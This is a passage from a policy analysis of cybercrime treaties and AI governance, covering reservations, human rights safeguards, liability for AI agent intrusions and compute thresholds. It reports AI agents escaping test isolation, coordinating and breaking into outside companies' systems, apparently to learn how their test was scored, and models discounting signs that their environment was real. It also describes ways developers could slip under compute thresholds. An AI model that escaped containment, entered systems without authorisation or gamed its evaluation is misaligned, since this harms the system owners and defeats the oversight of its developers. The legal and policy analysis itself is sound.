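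The Budapest Convention allows only the reservations it lists, while the UN treaty has no such list. General treaty law still bars reservations that conflict with a treaty's object and purpose, and other parties can object to reservations. But the first state to ratify the UN treaty excluded every article on sexual images, so the number of parties will be a poor measure of how many countries have agreed to ban the same images.

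### The human rights dispute

The treaty's critics object mainly to the evidence rules. Rights groups such as Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that the four-year threshold lets a government choose what counts as serious by setting a long sentence. Some countries punish same-sex relations, insults to the ruler or criticism of the state with more than four years in prison. The treaty could therefore help police collect messages about conduct that has nothing to do with hacking.

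The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of companies that includes Microsoft and Meta, called the text a "surveillance treaty". Companies worry about secret orders to intercept users' communications and about Article 28, which lets authorities order anyone who knows how a system works to provide information needed for a search. Security researchers fear prosecution for looking for faults without the owner's permission. The treaty lets states limit the offence of unauthorised access to cases of dishonest intent, but does not require that limit.

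Supporters point to several safeguards:

- Article 6 requires states to apply the treaty consistently with their human rights obligations. It adds that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of rights such as free expression and peaceful assembly.
- Article 24 requires limits on investigative powers under domestic law, including proportionality and, "as appropriate", review by a judge or another independent body.
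- Article 40 lets a state refuse assistance without dual criminality, or where a request would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. No state has to help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or sex.
- Article 36 means that a state need not transfer personal data where its data protection law forbids it.

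Iran called votes at the final session in 2024 to remove some of these safeguards and lost every one, according to Walker and Oliveira. Its attempt to delete the clause against suppressing rights failed by 102 votes to 23. The encyclopedia article *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Russia, India, Sudan and Venezuela among the states that supported the deletion. Earlier UN treaties on drugs and organised crime have no equally explicit clause.

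The safeguards work best when a democratic state receives an abusive request. If a government asks Germany for an exiled journalist's emails because she insulted its president, Germany has several grounds to refuse. The safeguards work much less well between two governments that both imprison people for insulting the president. The request then satisfies dual criminality, and the clause on political opinions lets a state refuse to help but does not forbid it from helping. Article 6 forbids the abuse, but the treaty gives the journalist no court in which to enforce that article.

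Supporters can answer that two such governments could exchange the emails anyway, under their own agreements or informally. The Budapest Convention, which many democracies regard as a success, has an even lower threshold for sharing evidence, and several of its parties have poor human rights records. The EU's main argument for joining the UN convention is that it gives EU members a legal basis to cooperate with many countries they have no agreement with. That would help a French prosecutor trying to trace a site through a host in one of those countries.

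Both sides have a good case because the treaty's value depends on who asks for evidence and about what. The critics' concern about speech offences is strongest for requests between authoritarian states, but those states could still use the treaty with one another if democracies refused to ratify it. A democracy that joins gains some influence over the rules, but it must also staff an office that can spot abusive requests among many ordinary ones.

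The parties' future meetings could provide some outside scrutiny. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), governments failed in January 2026 to agree on rules for those meetings, particularly on how non-governmental organisations could take part. The unresolved questions include how long accreditation lasts, when outside groups may speak, and whether they may refer to the situation in a specific country. A group that could not name a country would struggle to report that that country's police had misused the treaty.

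### The proposed protocol

UNODC, the treaty's secretariat, says the UN General Assembly has mandated negotiations on a supplementary protocol covering matters including further criminal offences. Grigory Lukyantsev of Russia's foreign ministry announced that talks would begin in Vienna in January 2027, according to *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Propp says only that the January meeting will consider negotiating a protocol.

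Anjum and Abdalla describe Russia's draft as reviving much of what Russia failed to get into the treaty. It covers extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI. A general clause would keep other intentional unlawful acts criminalised where they cause substantial harm through computer systems. Sergei Plokhov of the Russian prosecutor general's office has also called for definitions relating to AI, according to РАПСИ's *Генпрокуратура предложила расширить в конвенции ООН перечень киберпреступлений* (2026).

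China proposes making it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. This could bring into other countries' criminal law a restriction that Chinese AI services already face at home, and its effect would depend on who decided what was false. China also proposes possible liability for companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services and knew, or should have known, that criminals were using them. This would help against undressing apps, which depend on such suppliers, and resembles California's law on companies that keep serving deepfake sites.

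Brazil has raised the issue of technology-facilitated violence against women and children, which could include deepfakes. A clearly worded offence could bring adult deepfakes under the treaty's rules on evidence, whether or not it carried a four-year sentence.

The EU, the United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap before anyone creates new offences. The United Kingdom would check first whether the treaty is insufficient, and then whether other international agreements also leave a gap. Norway opposes new offences where computers do not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct. Anjum and Abdalla add that the treaty is already technology-neutral, so it still covers a listed offence committed with AI. This is right for fraud or images of existing children, but it does not help with Article 16, whose definition excludes most deepfakes because of how they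 are made.

The procedure leaves time to settle these disagreements. The conference of the parties cannot consider a protocol for adoption until at least 60 states have joined the treaty, 20 more than it needs to enter into force. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a protocol needs the votes of two-thirds of those present and voting. It would bind only the states that chose to join it, so a country could accept the treaty's rules on child abuse images while rejecting an offence of spreading false information. But if two states both accepted that offence, neither could cite a lack of dual criminality to refuse the other's request about a user's AI-generated political post.

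## What the cybercrime treaties imply for frontier AI

Both cybercrime treaties were written on the assumption that a person was behind every break-in. In 2026, AI agents entered outside companies' computers during tests at several frontier developers. These agents are programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of actions with little supervision.

In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, describes four break-ins by the company's models. Anthropic had told the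 models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted signs that the systems were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

### Who committed the offence

Both treaties require states to punish anyone who intentionally enters a computer system "without right". The companies whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to the tests, so the access was without right. Intent is much harder to establish. A program cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to show intent on the part of the people who ran the test.

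An engineer who starts such a test believing that the target is a simulation intends the agents to attack computers set up for that purpose, not a real company's server. Under the British Computer Misuse Act 1990, the intent need not concern any particular computer, so someone whose worm spreads at random can be guilty. But the offender must also know that the access is unauthorised, and an engineer who thought that the agents were confined did not know that.

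Some legal systems set a lower bar for intent. German courts treat a result as intended if the defendant recognised it as possible and accepted it. Under that standard, an incident in October would be easier to prosecute than one in July, because by then every large developer knew that agents could get out of a test. The prosecutor would still have to show that the engineers accepted the risk, rather than just trusting their safeguards too much.

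The treaties allow this difference. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the Budapest Convention leaves the meaning of "intentionally" to national law. Article 21(8) of the UN convention, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, likewise lets each state define offences and defences. States may also narrow the offence, for example by requiring the intruder to get past security measures or act dishonestly. The same badly isolated test could therefore be a crime in one country and not in another, even if both had implemented the treaty correctly.

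### Whether the company is liable

Article 18 of the UN convention requires states to make companies liable for "participation in the offences" that the convention lists. If no engineer had the necessary intent, Article 18 may not help a prosecutor, because a company can hardly participate in an offence that nobody committed.

Article 12 of the Budapest Convention covers a company whose managers failed to supervise, but only if that failure allowed "a natural person" under the company's authority to commit the offence for its benefit. An AI agent is not a natural person. Article 18 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime has no such wording, so a government could implement it with a law that makes a company liable for running a dangerous test badly, though the article does not require this.

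### Which state may prosecute

Suppose a developer in San Francisco runs a test on rented computers in Finland, and its AI agents enter a server in Lyon that belongs to a Dutch company. France has the strongest claim under Article 22 of the UN convention, because the server is on its territory. The explanatory report on the Budapest Convention, which has a similar rule, takes the same view of attacks from abroad. Finland could argue that part of the offence happened in its data centre. The Netherlands could claim jurisdiction if its law covers offences against its nationals, and the United States could if its law covers offences by its nationals.

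If several of these states investigate, they must consult each other "as appropriate", but the treaty gives none of them priority. The Budapest rules matter more to American developers for now, because the United States has not signed the UN convention.

French investigators could ask the United States to have the developer preserve its records of the test, which might contain evidence of what the engineers knew. Extraditing an engineer would be harder, because an American judge might decide that a careless test was not a crime under American law.

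### California's civil suit

According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On that theory the state has to show what OpenAI should have expected and what it failed to do, but does not have to find a person who intended the break-in. This fits what went wrong much better than a theory that requires intent. Each new incident also makes it harder for a developer to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

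The court has not yet ruled on the claim. Even if California wins, few other governments could follow its example, because OpenAI's headquarters, staff and money are in the state. A French regulator with the same complaint might face the problem Ofcom had with 4chan. The regulator also could not use the Budapest Convention to obtain OpenAI's records for a purely civil case, because the treaty provides for cooperation in criminal matters.

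The committee of states that oversees the Budapest Convention has set up a group to study some of these gaps. According to the Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence* (2026), the group is studying offences "against and by means of AI systems", whether current criminal law covers them, and questions of territory and jurisdiction. An earlier version of the group's mandate, also from the Council of Europe, listed negotiating a binding instrument among the options it could recommend, but the June 2026 version mentions only guidance notes and good practices as examples. The committee does not seem to be preparing a new treaty on AI crime, though the wording does not rule one out.

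### Tools designed or adapted for crime

Prosecutors could also look at whoever supplied the model. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention and Article 11 of the UN convention require states to punish people who make, sell, distribute or possess certain hacking tools. Two conditions have to hold:

- Somebody designed or adapted the program "primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems.
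- The person charged intends someone to use it for one of those offences.

The explanatory report describes the word "primarily" as a compromise. The Budapest drafters rejected covering only tools made exclusively for crime, because they thought prosecutors would rarely be able to prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every tool a criminal could use. According to the report, the wording they chose should exclude most dual-use tools, which have both lawful and criminal uses.

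A general-purpose model probably falls outside the offence because it is not designed primarily for crime. It translates, writes and answers questions, and both defenders and attackers use its ability to find software flaws. Knowing that a few customers misuse the model does not change what the developer designed it for.

The legal result can change if someone takes open weights, retrains them on attack material and sells the new version to criminals. The seller has adapted the program for hacking, and the seller's advertising may prove intent. WormGPT, a chatbot that its maker promoted on a hacking forum in 2023, came close to this description.

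| What the supplier does | Adapted primarily for hacking? | Intended for hacking? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a general-purpose model that some customers misuse | No | No | No offence |
| Publishes a general-purpose model after removing its refusals | Doubtful | Hard to prove | Probably no offence |
| Sells criminals a model retrained for attacks | Yes | Yes | Offence |
| Retrains a model for a security firm's authorised tests | Arguable | No, because the tests are lawful | No offence |
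| Sells criminals a model retrained to write scam letters | No | No, unless the scams involve hacking | Outside this offence, though the seller may be an accomplice to fraud |

The scam letters fall outside because the tool offence covers only the four hacking crimes. Fraud is a separate crime in both treaties.

A seller could also build an agent around the model without changing its weights, adding instructions and software for breaking into systems. Ansari notes that an agent's abilities can come as much from this surrounding software as from the model. A court could then find that the software was a criminal tool but the model was not, and the model's developer would escape liability even though the tool was useless without the model.

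Article 11(3) of the UN convention also lets a state opt out of most of the offence, as long as it still applies the offence to the sale or distribution of passwords and similar access data. A country could therefore allow the open sale of a model retrained for hacking and still comply with the convention.

### Reservations and havens

An AI treaty would probably regulate how companies build and use the most capable models, whereas the cybercrime treaties are about punishing individuals for harmful acts. The cybercrime treaties are still useful precedents for how states negotiate, join and weaken such agreements.

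The UN convention's preamble includes the aim of denying "safe havens" to cybercriminals, but the convention's optional limits let states keep some of these havens. The reservations that the Budapest Convention allows on synthetic images of children have the same effect. If an AI treaty allowed similar reservations, a developer could look for a country that had opted out of a rule the developer disliked.

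The effect of a reservation would depend on the activity. Hosting an image is cheap, so one permissive country is enough to keep it online. Few countries have the chips and electricity to train a frontier model, so most could opt out of a rule on training without attracting any developer. If the United States or China opted out, however, most of the world's AI computing capacity would be outside the rule. Reservations on releasing or hosting weights would be more dangerous, since any country with a file server could become a haven for a finished model.

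Reservations also have advantages. The United States needed its reservation on realistic images for constitutional reasons, and without it might have stayed out of the Budapest Convention. In that case, American investigators could not have used the convention to work with France in the CFAKE case.

A treaty can also let each party choose how to apply it, as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence does. The convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It bars reservations except for one that federal states may make. But it binds public authorities more firmly than companies, and each party chooses how to deal with private developers. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, records three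 choices. The EU will rely mainly on the AI Act, Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The United States and the United Kingdom have signed the convention but had not declared a choice by October 2026.

### Slow ratification

The AI convention enters into force once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. More than two years after it opened for signature, it has 21 signatories, but only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The EU counts as one of the five but is not a Council of Europe member state, so at least three member states still need to ratify.

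Ratification can be slow even in a well-established system. The Budapest Convention's Second Protocol, which lets investigators request some data directly from companies abroad, opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to enter into force. By December 2025, 52 states had signed it and two had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013–2025* (2026). The Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) records that the committee welcomed ratifications by Costa Rica and Hungary in June 2026.

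Delays in bringing a treaty into force benefit those who would have to change their practices under it. Frontier developers release major models every few months, so if a treaty took three years to enter into force, several generations would come out first. In that time, states that had not joined could attract developers or catch up with rivals.

The Budapest Convention is the best evidence against this pessimism. It needed only five ratifications to take effect and did so in less than three years. It kept growing without Russia or China, even while Russia pressed for a replacement at the UN. Brazil and Nigeria joined during that period, and Rwanda became the 78th party in January 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025).

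The Budapest Convention's influence extends well beyond its members. The Council of Europe estimates that by the end of 2025, 134 states, or 69% of UN members, had adopted most of its offences, and about 85% had at least drawn on it for their laws. Fewer states, 54%, had largely put its investigative powers in place. The Council runs the treaty and has an interest in its success, and it calls its own survey "cursory". Even so, the figures suggest that a treaty can change national law in countries that have not joined it.

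An AI treaty might not spread so easily, because states would have less reason to copy its rules voluntarily. A ban on hacking protects a country's own people and businesses even if its neighbours do nothing, whereas a limit on training powerful models burdens the country that adopts it while much of the benefit goes to others. That country may also fall behind a rival that has not signed. But a treaty on frontier training would need far fewer members to be effective, because so few countries could host the work.

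### Disputes over content

Like Russia, China, Iran and India pressed for the UN convention to cover more crimes, including speech offences, according to an article on the legal site Just Security. The article credits a coalition of democratic countries with keeping these additions out.

The dispute could resume over the proposed protocol. The Global Initiative, which studies organised crime, says governments cannot discuss the protocol until they settle the rules for their meetings. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States has questioned why there should be a protocol at all.

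An AI treaty would be at least as vulnerable, because governments already use "AI safety" to mean different things. Chinese rules treat political content as a safety matter. European rules deal with fake nudes, and American officials have complained about propaganda in Chinese models. If negotiators added all of these issues to a treaty about dangerous capabilities, any state that objected to one of them could hold up the provisions that the states agreed on.

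The Budapest drafters left racist and xenophobic content, which American free-speech law largely protects, out of the main treaty and put it in an optional protocol in 2003. In 2026 the committee was still encouraging parties to join that protocol, but disagreement over such content had not stopped countries from cooperating on hacking. Negotiators could similarly keep frontier training in a main AI treaty and leave synthetic media to separate agreements.

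### Models that never reach a market

European and British regulators can often regulate a foreign developer because it wants users in their markets. They lose this leverage when a developer keeps its strongest model for its own staff, for example to write software or help design the next model.

The EU AI Act applies to internally deployed AI systems with only narrow exceptions, according to legal research by Matteo Pistillo that Ansari cites. The Act covers a company that puts a system into service for its own use in the Union, even if it never sells the system, so a developer with staff in Paris might be covered. If only staff in San Francisco use the system, the connection with Europe is much weaker, although the Act's rule on output used in the Union might apply to some of the results.

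The recitals are more lenient, and under them the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model that the company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. "Essential" could be hard to interpret if, for example, a model writes most of a chatbot's code but no customer uses the model itself.

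Suppose a developer finishes a model in Texas in January and uses it internally until July, when it begins selling a smaller successor in Europe. If the January model gets into a Munich hospital's computers in March, nobody will have placed it on the EU market, and German prosecutors will face the problem of intent described above. Internal models do pose such risks. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

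The governments best able to regulate an internal model are therefore those of the countries where the developer has its computers, staff and headquarters, which for frontier models mostly means the United States and China. A developer could respond to a strict rule by moving the work, and would have much more reason to if the rule blocked training than if it only required paperwork. A rule covering every company headquartered in the country, wherever it trained, would be harder to escape. The American rule on rented chips already works similarly for companies based in China.

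### Thresholds for computing power

The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations has had American counterparts. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration revoked it. California's legislature passed a bill with the same 10^26 threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

The threshold is easy to measure, but developers can reach a given level of ability with less training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ways to do this:

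- Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data. They found a measurable gain in general performance once it used about 14% of the original training computation, and recommend counting it above 15%.
- Reusing an existing model, for example by distillation. This can cut the computation by up to about ten times.
- Expanding a smaller trained model into a larger one, which saves between 20% and 76%.
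- Using more computation when the model answers. Spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount on inference can save about 99% of the training computation.

A developer might ordinarily need 2 × 10^26 training operations, twenty times the EU threshold, to reach a certain level of performance. By using more computation at inference, it might need only 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the threshold, but each answer would then cost 100 to 1,000 times as much. That would be far too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but it could suit a company using the model for a small number of valuable internal tasks.

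Pistillo and Villalobos caution that their estimates come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. The EU rules are also harder to evade than the threshold alone would suggest. Under the Act's recitals, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data count towards the total, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. But Ansari finds that none of the threshold rules he compared imposes any duty on inference. He would keep thresholds as a first filter and add monitoring, verification and enforcement while the model is running.

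### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined possible legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period would directly restrict internal use, which market rules largely miss. Amodei opposes a general pause.

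| Measure | What it applies to | Does it cover a model used only inside its developer? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime treaties | Intentional crimes | Only if a person intends a crime | Budapest in force, UN convention not yet |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Public authorities' use of AI, and companies' use as each party decides | Mostly not, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy | One of five ratifications |
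| EU duties above 10^25 operations | General-purpose models on the EU market | Mostly not | In force |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier developers | Yes | Proposal for legislation |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Automated AI development | Yes | Request to the US government |

The AI convention might apply to the break-ins of 2026 through its exception for testing, since entering outside companies' systems can expose people's private data. But the convention lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and governments may put the most capable models in that category.

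### Criminal law, licensing and verification

The Budapest committee favours criminal law, as one would expect from members who work directly on cybercrime and electronic evidence. Its 2026 report puts "effective criminal justice action" at the centre of the treaty's purpose. Criminal law suits cases where people sell tools for crime or use a model to attack others, but it is a poor fit for a developer whose agents escape a test, because it requires a person with a guilty mind and generally applies after the damage is done.

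Amodei's outline is closer to licensing, since a government could stop a training run before anyone was harmed. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had supported his earlier call for a slowdown in September. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic could afford evaluators and waiting periods that a small competitor could not. But the rules would also restrict Anthropic's strongest models, which a company seeking only protection from small rivals would have little reason to request.

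A national licence would not bind developers in other countries. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for international tools because a company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead. If governments agreed on shared limits, each would want to check that the others were complying. The cybercrime treaties offer little guidance on this because they contain no inspections. They mainly require states to pass certain laws, which others can check by reading the statutes. Checking a promise to limit training would require evidence about what computers in another country were doing.

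Some of that evidence could come from cloud companies. Ansari cites a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for the US government to make cloud providers check who is renting computing power for advanced AI, much as banks check their customers. Ansari also points out that states could set up shared certification authorities, which no country can do alone. But he found that all his mechanisms are weak when a state runs the servers itself, and this weakness would matter most between rival governments.

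Verification would also need funding every year. The Budapest committee already depends on voluntary contributions, even though its members mostly meet, compare laws and train investigators. The project that supports its work will run out of funds by January 2027. Inspecting data centres in several countries would cost far more, and the money would have to come from the governments being inspected.
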